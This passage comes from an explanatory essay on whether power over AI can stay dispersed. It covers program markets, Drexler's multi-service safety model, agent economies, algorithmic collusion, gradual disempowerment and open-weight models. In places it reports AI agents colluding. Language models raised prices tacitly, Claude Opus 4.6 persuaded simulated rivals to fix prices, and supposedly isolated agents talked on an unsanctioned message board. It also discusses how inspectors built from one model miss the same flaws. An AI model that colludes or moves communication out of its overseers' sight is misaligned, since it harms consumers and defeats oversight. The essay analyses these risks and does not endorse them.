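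Miller and Drexler relied on Hayek's argument about knowledge but not his argument about freedom, since they saw no moral reason to give simple programs autonomy. They also expected "islands of central direction in a sea of trade", because haggling over a tiny transaction uses more resources than it saves. The economist Ronald Coase had given the same explanation for why companies exist in 1937. Competition would determine how large the islands became, and the argument doesn't require them to be small.

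### An auction for processor time

A processor switches rapidly between programs, giving each a short slice of time. Auctioning the slices is difficult because a waiting program isn't running, so it can't raise its bid and may wait forever if its first bid was too low. *Incentive Engineering* (Drexler and Miller, 1988) proposes placing bids on "escalators" that raise them automatically. A program chooses a fast escalator, a slow one, or a stationary one for a fixed bid. The highest bidder gets the next slice and pays the second-highest bid. If the winner needs more time, it joins an escalator again at the bottom.

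Suppose a video call's bid rises by 5 cents per slice and a backup's by 2 cents, while a program that sorts old photos has a fixed bid of 3 cents. The call ends after the third slice.

| Slice | Call's bid | Backup's bid | Photo sorter's bid | Winner | Price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | Call | 3 |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | 3 | Call | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 3 | Backup | 5 |
| 4 | – | 2 | 3 | Photo sorter | 2 |
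| 5 | – | 4 | 3 | Backup | 3 |

The urgent call gets most of the computing time while it lasts, the backup still gets a turn, and the photo sorter runs only when the price of time is low. A winner's own bid doesn't set the price, so a program with a fixed bid can bid what the slice is worth to it without guessing what the others will offer.

A rich program could still shut others out by always joining at a very high bid. Drexler and Miller therefore suggest a cap on starting bids. Any bid on the fastest escalator will eventually rise past the cap, after which no newcomer can outbid it. The cap protects poorer programs from exclusion, but it is a rule the auction house imposes, and it doesn't help a program that can't pay at all. Likewise, programs rent memory, and the landlord evicts those that run out of money.

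### What Spawn found

*Spawn* (Waldspurger, Hogg and colleagues, 1992) describes a working market of this kind, which a group at Xerox's research centre in Palo Alto built to sell idle time on office workstations. Each user's task received a steady income and used it to bid for time on other people's machines, typically in one-minute slices. Running the market used about 10 per cent of the computing power it sold.

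Money worked well as a way to set priorities among tasks. In a simulation with 64 machines, three tasks with incomes in the ratio 3:2:1 got processor time in the ratio 2.95:1.77:1. On a real network of six machines with no central scheduler, a new task with 70 per cent of all the income soon got about 60 per cent of the processor time.

Prices were less orderly. When three bidders with incomes of $1, $2 and $3 per round competed for one machine, individual prices swung between $3 and $8, although the average was $6, as it had to be if the bidders eventually spent everything. Waldspurger and colleagues concluded that it might be better to drop the auction and divide each machine's time in proportion to income. For a single, well-understood good, this produces the same division more directly.

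Spawn provides little evidence about domination, because human administrators decided how much income users with heavy needs received. Its designers also hadn't protected it against forged money or cheating. They warned that computer markets could be less stable than human ones, because programs might be less varied than people and would decide much faster.

Large markets of programs didn't follow, for reasons Miller and Drexler had already suggested. In small systems the accounting uses more resources than it saves, and programmers kept finding other ways to manage bigger ones. Amazon did begin auctioning its spare computing power to competing buyers in 2009, but it was always the only seller, and in 2017 it switched to smoother prices that it sets itself.

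### Many services instead of one mind

Drexler later applied similar thinking to advanced AI. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, Drexler (2019) argues that highly capable AI is more likely to arrive as a large collection of services, including services that develop new ones. Many earlier writers on the dangers of AI had instead imagined a single agent that would improve itself until it could overpower everyone. A service can be highly capable without having broad goals. For example, a translation system can draw on extensive knowledge of the world and still have no goal beyond translating the sentence it is given.

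Several safeguards are supposed to stop any of these systems from dominating. Each has a limited task and limited resources, so trying to gain power would waste effort, and training would tend to remove that behaviour. The systems that build AI are separate from the ones they build. For important decisions, some systems make proposals, others look for faults, and people choose. If one system designs a waterworks and five others inspect the design, a dangerous flaw gets through only if each of the five misses or hides it.

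Drexler thinks AI systems would find it difficult to hide collusion under the right conditions. Collusion is easier among a few similar systems that interact repeatedly and can see what the others do. It is harder among many systems with different histories and opposing objectives, especially if each makes a single decision, knows little about the rest, and could expose the scheme by defecting. He adds that engineers already have good reasons to build systems the second way, because varied critics find more mistakes.

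He accepts that services could help people who mean harm, and that a set of connected services might begin to behave like an agent. He also worries that people will deliberately build agents with open-ended goals, such as making money. This last possibility now looks like the main weakness in his account. AI companies sell general-purpose agents that work for hours on loosely defined tasks, and these are more useful than a translation service to someone who wants to get rich.

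### Economies of agents

Agents that act for different people will often have to deal with one another. *Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two assistants trying to book the same holiday accommodation for their users. One gives way in return for payment in a currency that only agents use, and later spends that currency on something its user cares about more.

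Tomašev and colleagues, most of whom work at Google DeepMind, classify economies of AI agents by whether anyone planned them and by how easily events inside them affect the human economy. They expect an unplanned and highly connected one to emerge. As a warning, they cite the "flash crash" of May 2010, when automated trading helped cause American share prices to plunge within minutes. Giving agents a separate currency, with controls on exchanging it for dollars, might keep a crash among them from spreading to the human economy. Many companies and countries would have to maintain these controls, since any one of them could undermine them.

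Another fear is that people with better agents will get better deals, and that thousands of small negotiations will add up to a large advantage. Anthropic's Project Deal (2026), in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 of the company's employees, offers some evidence. Employees with a more capable model did better. Those with the weaker one didn't seem to notice that they were losing out, and people who can't tell that their agent is bad have no reason to switch.

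Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional AGI Safety*, consider a danger in Drexler's picture. A group of agents with complementary skills could have general abilities that none of its members has, so testing the agents one at a time would miss them. They propose that agents trade inside closed or partly closed markets, with audits, reputation records, and human oversight. These checks require someone to run the market. That operator would have considerable power over everyone whose agent needs to trade there, because it would decide who may enter and whose record counts.

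Miller and Drexler noticed in 1988 that a bad reputation doesn't hurt an agent that can easily take a new name. They proposed relying on good reputations instead, and letting newcomers post a cash bond that they would lose if they cheated. This works even in permissionless systems, but it favours agents whose owners have money or joined early.

### Bargaining through a personal agent

Seb Krier, who works on policy at Google DeepMind, gave a more hopeful account in *Coasean Bargaining at Scale* (2025), written in a personal capacity. It starts from another of Coase's ideas, that if bargaining cost nothing, a polluter and the neighbours could settle their dispute themselves, whichever of them held the legal right. In practice, finding one another, agreeing on terms and enforcing a deal are expensive, so governments impose a general rule. Krier thinks that personal AI agents could do the bargaining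 for almost nothing.

One of his examples is the route of a delivery lorry. Suppose a street has 40 households, each with an agent that charges 3 cents for the lorry's fumes, and a detour would cost $1.50. Driving through costs $1.20, so the lorry takes the street. If one household has a child with asthma and its agent charges 50 cents instead, the total rises to $1.67 and the lorry takes the detour.

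Krier expects coalitions to protect people against the rich. If a factory wants to pollute a poor district, the agents of 10,000 residents could instantly agree on a joint price. The residents would form the kind of union of the weak that Emerson described, without spending years organising it. Companies that supply disloyal agents would lose customers. The state would pay for basic agents for people who couldn't afford them, enforce contracts, and forbid acts that no payment could make acceptable, such as releasing a pathogen. On some matters, each person would have an equal vote, whatever their wealth.

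Krier's scheme makes coalitions easier to form for the powerful as well as the weak. If 10,000 residents can combine in an instant, so can five cement companies, and each company has more at stake than each resident. The scheme therefore makes it easier both to resist concentrated power and to build it, and which effect is larger depends more on antitrust law than on the agents.

Lower bargaining costs also don't remove the incentive to lie. When a developer needs the consent of a whole neighbourhood, Krier suggests that owners privately state the least they would accept and all receive a common price, so that they gain nothing by exaggerating. But if nobody can be forced to accept, the common price has to satisfy the owner who asks for the most, and that owner gains by asking for more. The economists George Mailath and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1990 that when everyone has a veto and private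 information, worthwhile deals become less likely as the group grows. Krier also suggests a tax, like the Harberger tax, on the high prices people name. This might work, but owners could no longer simply refuse.

Krier acknowledges a deeper problem, which he takes from the economist Daron Acemoglu. A ruler can break any bargain because nobody above him can enforce it. Krier hopes that public prices and automated audits would make breaking a bargain more embarrassing, but publicity did not prevent the closure of *Apple Daily*.

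Switching between agents may also be harder than he expects. *The Coasean Singularity?*, a study of AI agents by economists, finds that much depends on whether the agents work within one platform or across several. An assistant that can compare every shop weakens the large shopping sites, but one supplied by a shopping site may never search other sites.

### Copies and landlords

All these proposals depend on premise 4 of the dispersal argument, that the separate holders can resist or leave and don't collude. It isn't obvious what counts as a separate holder when the holders act through AI. If 1,000 people each own an agent and 600 of the agents run on one company's model, a majority takes 501 holders if we count owners, but only one if we count companies.

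Copies of a model can work against each other. Two copies of a chess program will each try to win, and two copies of a language model can argue for opposite parties in a lawsuit. But copies tend to make the same mistakes, so Drexler's five inspectors would catch fewer flaws if they were copies of one model. Suppose each inspector misses a tenth of all dangerous flaws. If they miss them independently, one flaw in 100,000 gets past all five. If they all miss the same flaws, one in ten does. If half of each inspector's misses come from a weakness they all share, about one in twenty does, so the other four inspectors only halve the number of flaws that one inspector would miss.

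Using models from different companies helps less than one might hope, because they often make the same mistakes. Elliot Kim and colleagues compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025). On one set of tests, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Larger and more accurate models made especially similar errors, even when different companies had built them.

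Drexler also relies on keeping systems ignorant of one another, which may be hard. The evaluation group METR found in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (August 2026) that about 1,200 supposedly isolated OpenAI agents had communicated on an unsanctioned message board.

An agent's owner usually rents the model and the computers it runs on, so she also depends on the companies that supply them. In June 2025 Anthropic gave Windsurf, a company that made coding software, less than a week's notice before cutting most of Windsurf's direct access to Claude models. There were reports at the time that Anthropic's competitor OpenAI was about to buy Windsurf. Windsurf could turn to other suppliers, but its customers had chosen it partly for Claude. Anthropic had an understandable business reason, but it didn't need to justify its decision to Windsurf or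 its customers.

A common supplier can sometimes coordinate its customers directly. The US Justice Department sued the software company RealPage in 2024, alleging that it used confidential data from competing landlords to recommend rents to all of them. RealPage denied wrongdoing and agreed to a settlement in November 2025 that restricts its use of such data. A tenant who moved to a different landlord's flat might find that the same program had helped to set both rents.

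### Experiments with prices

Programs can also keep prices high without sharing a supplier or exchanging messages. In *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (2020), Emilio Calvano and colleagues had two simple learning programs compete to sell similar products. In every round, each program chose one of 15 prices, with access only to the previous round's prices, and learned by trial and error which choices brought more profit.

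Calvano and colleagues measured the result with

Δ = (π − π<sub>N</sub>) / (π<sub>M</sub> − π<sub>N</sub>),

where π is the programs' average profit, π<sub>N</sub> the profit under ordinary competition and π<sub>M</sub> the profit of a perfect cartel. Competition gives 0 and a cartel gives 1. The programs reached about 0.85. If competition would have earned each seller $100 and a cartel $150, they would have made about $142.

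The programs had also learned to punish price cuts. When the researchers forced one program to cut its price, the other cut its own, and both prices went back up over the next few rounds. Adding sellers weakened the collusion but didn't end it, with Δ falling to 0.64 for three sellers and 0.56 for four. But the programs needed hundreds of thousands of rounds of practice, more than any real shop could give them.

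Language models can set prices above the competitive level without such practice. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Sara Fish, Yannai Gonczarowski and Ran Shorrer had two copies of GPT-4 set prices for 300 rounds. The copies couldn't communicate, but each had access to past prices and its own notes. Prices rose well above the competitive level. They rose further when the instructions stressed long-term profit than when the instructions mentioned that a lower price usually sells more, although neither version suggested cooperating. The models' notes often referred to avoiding a price war.

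A later model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, went further. Andon Labs, a company that tests AI agents, had several models run competing vending machines in a simulation and told them to do whatever it took to maximise their bank balance. *Opus 4.6 on Vending-Bench* (2026) reports that Opus 4.6 wrote to its competitors and persuaded them to charge the same prices, $2.50 for most items and $3 for water. This is ordinary price-fixing, which is illegal when companies do it. The less explicit behaviour in the other two experiments is harder to challenge under antitrust law, because cases usually require some form of agreement.

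Simulated markets are simpler than real ones, but German petrol stations, many of which began using pricing software around 2017, provide a real-world parallel. In *Algorithmic Pricing and Competition*, Stephanie Assad and colleagues (2024) found that in places with two or three stations, profit margins rose only once all of them had adopted the software. The researchers had to infer which stations used it from sudden changes in how they set prices, so the finding is less certain than a laboratory result.

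Buyers' agents have weaknesses too. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), researchers led by Microsoft simulated a market with 100 customers' agents and 300 businesses' agents. The customers' agents tended to accept the first offer, so replying quickly gave a business 10 to 30 times as much advantage as offering better quality. Such a market rewards businesses with the fastest machines. Newer models may be less likely to accept the first offer, but a business can also train its agent to exploit whatever tendencies they have.

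### Losing power without a winner

Jan Kulveit, Raymond Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, argue that people could lose control of their societies even if no agent or company ever came to dominate the rest. Their reasoning goes roughly like this:

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people partly because people vote, buy and complain, and partly because these systems can't run without human workers, taxpayers and soldiers.
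2. As AI becomes cheaper and better at this work, companies and governments that keep using people fall behind those that don't.
3. Institutions that need people less have less reason to look after them, and people have less to withhold.
4. Losses in one area make the others worse. A government that lives off taxes on AI companies, for instance, has reason to favour those companies over its voters.
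5. People could end up permanently unable to change course, and perhaps unable to meet their basic needs.

The third step applies Emerson's equation to everyone at once. It also extends the case of Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's café managers, who lose bargaining power when headquarters can copy what they know. Governments with large oil revenues are a rough precedent, since many of them depend little on taxing their citizens and are not very accountable to them. Norway is an exception, but it was a democracy long before it found oil.

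This argument is awkward for supporters of dispersal because competition causes the harm. A thousand companies could each replace their workers without colluding or holding a large market share. Splitting these companies into two thousand would leave the workers just as replaceable and make it harder for the companies to agree to slow down.

Drexler had offered a partial reply six years earlier. He granted that competition would push people to let AI make split-second decisions, as in missile defence or share trading. But he argued that strategy seldom has to be so fast, and that an AI system able to make an excellent decision could also present a few excellent options. He therefore expected senior decision-makers to keep their authority, with little competitive disadvantage. This may well be true of generals and chief executives, but it doesn't help the people who work for them, whose influence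 came from being needed. And a leader who can't judge the options without the system's advice may not really be making the decision.

Another reply is that people would still own the AI systems through shares and pensions, that they could still vote, and that loyal systems would warn their owners about the danger. Ownership gives people an income without work, but many people own little, and property rights last only while the state protects them. Votes are a stronger safeguard because they don't depend on the voter's usefulness, but a government that no longer needed its citizens' work or taxes would find it easier to ignore an election.

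Krier's personal agents would make everyone a better negotiator, but an agent can only bargain over what the other side stands to gain. If an employer earns $40 an hour from a worker's labour and has no substitute for her, a skilled agent might get her $35 of that. If a machine can do the same work for $5 an hour, no employer has reason to pay her much more than $5, however good her agent is.

Economists often argue that people will still have work because computing power is limited and will be most profitable where its advantage is greatest. This is a sound reason to expect some jobs to remain, but it doesn't guarantee that they will pay enough to live on. People also kept, and in many countries gained, political power through two centuries of mechanisation. But the machines of that period needed large numbers of workers to run them, so this history is a weak guide to what will happen with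 machines that don't.

*Gradual Disempowerment* is mostly a theoretical argument, with no way to predict how fast the process would go or measure how far it has gone. It recommends tracking how much influence people still have and limiting the use of AI in some roles. A country could, for example, require judges and military officers to be human. Such rules would be easiest to keep where the country faces little competition, but an army that had to wait for human officers while its enemy didn't would be under great pressure to drop the requirement.

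## Open-weight models and access to computing power

Giving everyone an AI agent won't make them independent if a few suppliers control the models and computers the agents run on. Premise 1 of the dispersal argument is that domination depends on controlling a resource people can't do without. In AI, several resources could fit this description, because a chain of separate industries produces each AI system.

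### Who holds each layer

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* divides the AI supply chain into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. Within the model layer, it helps to separate training, the process that produces a model, from the weights, the numbers that result, because a company can give away its weights and keep the machines that produced them.

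Chip making is the most concentrated layer. Nvidia designs most AI chips, TSMC in Taiwan manufactures nearly all of the most advanced ones, and the Dutch company ASML is the only seller of the machines that print their finest patterns. But Nvidia also depends on its largest customers. Four or five of them supply about half of its data-centre revenue, according to Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. By Emerson's equation, this gives them some power over Nvidia, which a university that wants fifty chips does not have.

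Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 per cent in early 2024, Epoch AI estimates. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026) puts the share of Alphabet's Google at about a quarter, equivalent to some 5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Chinese companies together owned just over 5 per cent, excluding smuggled chips and computers they rent abroad. If the other four American companies had equal shares, the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), a measure of market concentration, would be at least about 1,150, which American merger regulators would call moderately concentrated.

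That figure makes the layer look more dispersed than it is, because the five companies are subject to the same government. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the computing power shipped since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10 per cent to China. Premise 4 requires that nobody can coerce the holders one by one, but the US government has legal authority over most of them.

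Stanciuc (2026), in *Big Tech has now committed more than $3 trillion*, an article for The Next Web, reports a Bloomberg count of the further spending that the same five companies have committed to. Alphabet accounts for more than $1 trillion and Meta for more than $800 billion. About $1.3 trillion of the total is for leases that haven't started, some of which last 30 years, and $1.9 trillion is for other orders. The total is a rough guide to the companies' plans because they report these commitments in different ways and some of the money is unrelated to data centres.

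Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power five leading developers were using in December 2025, for research and training as well as for serving customers. OpenAI used the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100 chips, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI lab 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. The margins of error are wide enough that Google DeepMind may have used more than OpenAI. Together the five used a little under a third of the world's total, but Epoch AI expects that they may use a much larger share within a few years.

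OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of their hardware. Anthropic rents most of its computers from Google and Amazon, which also own shares in it. Both companies also operate in deployment, the layer where customers get access to models. Linford (2026), in *Broadcom's reported $42B loan tightens AI's financing loop*, notes that 47 per cent of Anthropic's sales go through them. Counting the companies in each layer separately misses this overlap. Google designs chips, owns data centres and trains its own models, and it is also a supplier, shareholder and distributor for Anthropic, a competitor.

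These layers give different kinds of power. A chip supplier can hold a laboratory back for years, but it can't read a customer's messages or change the answers she gets. The company that runs the model, the layer nearest the user, can do both whenever it likes, which is closer to domination in Pettit's sense. Releasing weights is meant to limit that company's power.

### What a download transfers

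On 4 November 2026 Moonshot AI, a company in Beijing, published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro. Since then, anyone with enough storage has been able to keep a copy. A law firm can run the model in its own building, so its clients' papers don't go to an outside company. A hospital can train it further on its own records. Researchers can study what happens inside it, which outsiders can't do with the leading closed models. Moonshot can't alter or recall these copies, or find out who has them.

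*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the British government's AI Security Institute, lists most of these benefits, and points out that the same facts stop a developer from monitoring misuse or repairing a safeguard after release. Open weights also protect users from being cut off. When Anthropic restricted Windsurf's direct access to Claude, Windsurf could still get some access through other companies that Anthropic allowed to host the model, but it said they didn't have enough capacity. A company that had built its product on Kimi's weights could also lose its hosting provider, but it could move the model to any other provider with enough chips, or run it on its own machines.

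Open-weight releases don't include everything used to make the model. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found none that came with the full recipe for its training data. Without that, outsiders can't rebuild a model from scratch or check what went into it. Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2026) argue that each component of an AI system can be more or less open, with its own trade-offs, so calling a whole system "open" can mislead, as "decentralised" does.

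Downloading a model also does not provide the chips needed to train it further. Kimi K3.1 Pro is an improved version of an earlier open model, Kimi K3. According to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, the improvement came from much more training in the later stages. Anyone who had downloaded K3 was free to try the same thing, but hardly anyone had the computing power to do it.

### One user and a million

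Moonshot's Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, the numbers that make up its weights (Willison, 2026). If K3.1 Pro is the same size and its parameters are compressed to half a byte each, as is common, its weights take up 1.4 terabytes. Five Nvidia B300 chips, with 288 gigabytes of memory each, would just hold the weights, but running the model takes more memory, so the practical minimum is a standard eight-chip server.

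Suppose the server costs $500,000 and lasts four years. With electricity, it comes to about $140,000 a year before paying anyone to maintain it. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) lists Moonshot's own prices as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. Someone who has the model read 100,000 tokens (roughly 75,000 words) and write 10,000 tokens each day would pay Moonshot 30 cents a day, or about $110 a year. Running the model on a server used by nobody else would cost that person over a thousand times as much, because the server would be idle nearly all the time.

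For a million such users, processing matters more than memory. The model uses only some of its parameters for each token, about 104 billion according to 字母榜's *K3.1 Pro让了一只手，仍吊打GPT-6 Astra* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site. Each of those parameters takes about two operations, so the sum goes like this:

- A million people using 110,000 tokens a day each need about 1.27 million tokens a second.
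- At 208 billion operations per token, that is about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ operations a second.
- If an H100 manages 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, the average load takes about 660 of them. Allowing three times as many for busy hours gives about 2,000.

If each chip rents for $3 an hour, this costs about $53 million a year. The true cost could easily be two or three times higher, because models use chips less efficiently when writing than when reading, and long documents need extra computation.

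| Who runs Kimi K3.1 Pro | Hardware | Rough cost per user per year |
|---|---|---|
| One person with her own server | 8 B300 chips | $140,000 |
| A hospital whose 2,000 staff share a server | 8 B300 chips | $70 |
| A service with a million users | 2,000 H100 chips | $53 |
| Moonshot, for a paying customer | None of her own | $110 |

The hardware prices are assumptions, but the pattern would hold even if they were far off. Nearly all the saving comes from sharing one server among about two thousand people, and growing to a million saves little more. An open-weight model of this size therefore suits hospitals, universities and medium-sized companies. It does not make an individual independent, although she could hire one of many competing hosts. That competition is reflected in prices. AISI calculated that a long test of hacking skill cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $46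 with GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model that got equally far.

Smaller models can run on a home computer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page includes an August 2025 finding that models small enough for a consumer graphics card match the performance of the best models within a year. An individual can therefore have a model that nobody can take away, though its performance may be up to a year behind the best.

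### How far behind open models are

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures how long large open-weight models lag behind closed ones. The lag is the time between the first day a publicly available closed model scored at least as well on a common index and the day the open model's weights became public.

| Open-weight model | Days behind at release |
|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 71 |
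| DeepSeek-R1 | 130 |
| Kimi K3 | 95 |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 64 |
| Amazon Ergo | 175 |

By 3 December 2026 the lag was 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro, the best open model, and 177 days for Ergo, the best American open model. The lag grows by a day for each day without a better open model, and none had appeared in the 29 days since Kimi's release.

Other measures give a similar range. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its general index in early 2026. In cybersecurity, AISI found a lag of four to seven months, compared with six to ten through most of 2025. Barry reached the figure in *Open-weight models trail closed models in cyber capabilities by 6–7 months* by testing GLM-5.3 for Epoch AI in October 2026. Moonshot launched Kimi K3.1 Pro a week later, which may have narrowed the gap.

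Developers can train a model to do well on popular tests, which would make the lag look shorter than it is. Epoch AI found some support for this suspicion with a less obvious test, in which open models were about seven months behind on questions about photographs of half-built IKEA furniture. Raschka adds that closed laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private. His figures therefore compare models the public can download with models it can rent, and are weak evidence of what the laboratories themselves can use.

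China leads in open-weight models but owns only about a twentieth of the world's AI computing power, which suggests that success doesn't depend on computing power alone. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* describes Moonshot as competing with Anthropic and OpenAI "with far, far fewer resources". But followers have an easier job than the developers of the strongest models, because they know which methods worked and can train on a stronger model's answers. If the developers at the front slowed down or hid their work better, the followers might slow down too.

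### When three months is a long time

A fixed delay between closed and open models matters more as progress gets faster. Mozilla compared models by the length of the tasks they can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would take, and estimated that open models were 4.4 months behind. Closed models were doubling their task length every 5.5 months, so they could finish tasks 2^(4.4/5.5), or about 1.74, times as long as open models could. If the doubling time fell to two months and the delay stayed the same, the ratio would be 4.6. With a doubling time of one month, it would be 21.

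Such a ratio is dangerous where people compete. A trading firm with a slightly better model can take money from all the others, and an attacker only needs to be ahead of its target. The ratio is most dangerous in AI research, because a laboratory whose private model speeds up its work may extend its lead.

Mozilla's figures are also grounds for optimism, because the length of the tasks that open models could complete was doubling every 3.9 months. If the trends for open and closed models both continued, the gap would close in about eleven months. They may well not continue, because it is easier for open models to catch up with closed ones than to overtake them.

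For much ordinary work, though, such as summarising a clinic's letters, the lag hardly matters because the task doesn't need the most capable model. A commenter on *How far behind are open models* suggests that an open model becomes useful to an experienced programmer once it passes an absolute threshold of capability, however good the best closed model is by then.

The lag also limits what a closed supplier can threaten. If a company cuts off a customer or triples its prices, the customer can go through the trouble of switching to an open model and end up about three months behind. Most businesses could tolerate that. In Emerson's terms, open models make users less dependent on closed laboratories even when nobody switches. They help much less when a country or a competitor has to match the laboratories' best private systems.

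### The case for openness

In July 2026 Boaz Barak, a computer scientist at Harvard who also works on safety at OpenAI, set out a general version of the case in the essay *All Watched Over*. He accepts that more computing power means more intelligence, but denies that this settles who should be in charge, writing that "No party should have a monopoly on intelligence." He applies this to governments, to laboratories that consider themselves careful, and to AI systems with good values. Barak grants that the risks are real, but notes that there were also real Soviet spies in the McCarthy period, and thinks Americans gave up too much freedom to catch them. He also doubts that power concentrated now would be dispersed later, because revolutions that start that way often end in authoritarian rule.

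His model is the American system of checks and balances, which supports the case for checks more directly than the case for diffusion. A court that could overrule an AI company would satisfy his principle even if the company never released its model weights. If it did release them, the people who downloaded them still couldn't block the company's later decisions.

In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, Andy Konwinski, a co-founder of the software company Databricks, makes a more practical proposal. He starts from a policy that let Anthropic quietly worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training a competitor. Anthropic dropped the policy after complaints. Konwinski objects that the company had "assumed the decision was theirs to make", and writes that "good intentions are not a governance system". As in Pettit's argument, the objection is to the company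 having the power, whether or not it used it well.

Konwinski also argues that openness makes AI safer, because medicine and aviation improved when many people could look for mistakes. The argument is persuasive for faults that outsiders can find and the developer can then fix, but weaker for dangerous abilities, because publishing the weights can't be undone.

He would accept some limits on openness. He wants a research commons, funded with public and charitable money, that would let scientists work near the frontier without joining a private laboratory. He concedes that the commons wouldn't match the largest budgets, but hopes that having less money would lead its researchers to ideas the laboratories overlook. His precedent is the internet, which stayed open because particular people chose open protocols. But a protocol costs nothing to copy, while training a new frontier model costs billions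 of dollars. The internet's openness also didn't extend to the services built on it. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the big technology companies benefited from the open internet and then built a closed structure on top of it.

Samuel Vance-Law and Kyle Bligen cover more ground in *Alternatives to Concentrated AI*, published by the Decentralization Research Center in October 2026. They interviewed 36 people who build or study alternatives, looked at nearly thirty working systems, institutions and standards, and came to four findings:

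1. Concentration need not be where AI development ends up.
2. The alternatives don't have to match the frontier.
3. Chip manufacturing and frontier-scale training are still concentrated, but working systems exist everywhere else.
4. Most of the alternatives fall outside the safety debate, which concerns a few frontier systems.

The second finding fits the examples Mozilla gives. A broadcaster in New Zealand builds speech models for the Māori language, and farmers in East Africa diagnose disease in cassava leaves with a model that runs on their phones without a signal. Existing models are good enough for this work, and they do free people from depending on a distant company for those particular jobs.

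Whether the alternatives limit anyone's power depends on the third finding, and the exceptions to that finding are the two layers that the others rely on. A system can also work without being widely used. GitHub's competitors all work, but most programmers use GitHub. The people who build alternatives are a good source on what is possible, but they have a motive to be optimistic about how widely it will spread.

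### Who keeps releasing?

Open-weight models come from companies that could stop releasing them, and the people who rely on these models have had no say in what the companies or the government decided. SemiAnalysis' *Are Open Models Catching Up* calls Meta's Llama 2, from 2023, the first open model to approach the frontier. In 2024 Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, published an essay arguing that open AI was the way forward, but a year later he wrote that Meta would have to be careful about what it released. According to Mozilla, a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026, while policymakers in Washington debated a ban and decided against one.

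Companies release weights when it benefits them. A laboratory that is behind can win users and reputation by giving away what its competitors sell. Amazon, which released Ergo, earns money when people rent its computers to run any model. Moonshot sold access to Kimi K3.1 Pro for twelve days before it published the weights, and could wait longer next time. A company has the least reason to release weights when it has taken the lead and could charge for its model, so the developer of the best open model may stop releasing weights at about the time it takes the overall lead.

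Released weights would remain available after such a decision, just as copyleft code remains available after its author changes their mind. But an old model falls behind as others improve. If all open-weight releases had stopped on 3 December 2026, Raschka's lag would be over fifteen months a year later.

A financial crash could end many open-weight releases at once. In the Brookings article *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, Wheeler (2026) warns that dominant firms could absorb their rivals after a railway-style collapse unless regulators act first. American railways consolidated after the Panic of 1873, and by the early 1900s seven financial groups controlled two thirds of the country's railway mileage, according to Princeton CITP's *Why the GenAI Infrastructure Boom May Break Historical Patterns*.

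A crash could also help outsiders. When telephone companies went bankrupt after 2000, they left behind so much unused optical fibre that newcomers could buy bandwidth cheaply. Chips age faster than fibre, so any bargain would be brief, and buyers would need money when it was scarce. Even the largest companies might not have it, since the spending has already pushed Alphabet and Meta into negative free cash flow, according to Stanciuc. Princeton CITP suggests that research on open-weight models could itself be a useful legacy of a crash. This is plausible for existing models, since a bankrupt laboratory's published weights would still work, but the laboratory would not release another model.

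### Publicly owned computing

Governments could provide some of what companies might withdraw, and several already own large supercomputers. Britain's Isambard-AI has 5,448 Nvidia chips, Switzerland's Alps has 10,752, and Germany's JUPITER has about 24,000. Each chip is roughly equal to an H100 for AI work, and the total of about 40,000 was 0.2 per cent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. OpenAI alone was using 43 times as much. The public machines also have to serve climate scientists and chemists.

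A Swiss public consortium trained the Apertus model on Alps. Mozilla notes that the consortium released the training data and code as well as the weights, which no company did for any of the open models in Mozilla's survey. The larger version of Apertus has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion tokens. Training it took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, by the usual rule of six operations per parameter per token. OpenAI's whole computing fleet at the end of 2025 could have done that many operations in two and a half hours.

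The European Union has planned up to five "gigafactories" with about 100,000 advanced chips each. If each chip had the computing power of two and a half H100s, all five together would slightly exceed what Anthropic was using in December 2025. The market for AI computing power would be much larger by the time they opened, because the amount added each quarter doubles about every nine months, according to Bogaart and colleagues. Governments won't train the leading models unless they spend on the scale of the five American companies or can pool scattered machines over the internet.

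They could run them, however. By the estimate above, a machine the size of JUPITER could serve Kimi K3.1 Pro to about twelve million ordinary users. A country that did this would have a fallback if foreign companies cut off its access, and its schools and hospitals could use a strong model without sending their data abroad. It would still need someone else to release the weights.

Public ownership also creates the risk that a minister who controls the only affordable computers could refuse them to a newspaper or university that criticised the government. Hayek had a similar fear about a state that was the only employer. In Europe, scientific committees usually decide who gets time on public machines, which makes such a refusal harder. The danger is small while people can also rent from a dozen companies, but it would grow if the public machines became the only option.

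## Training AI models on many owners' computers

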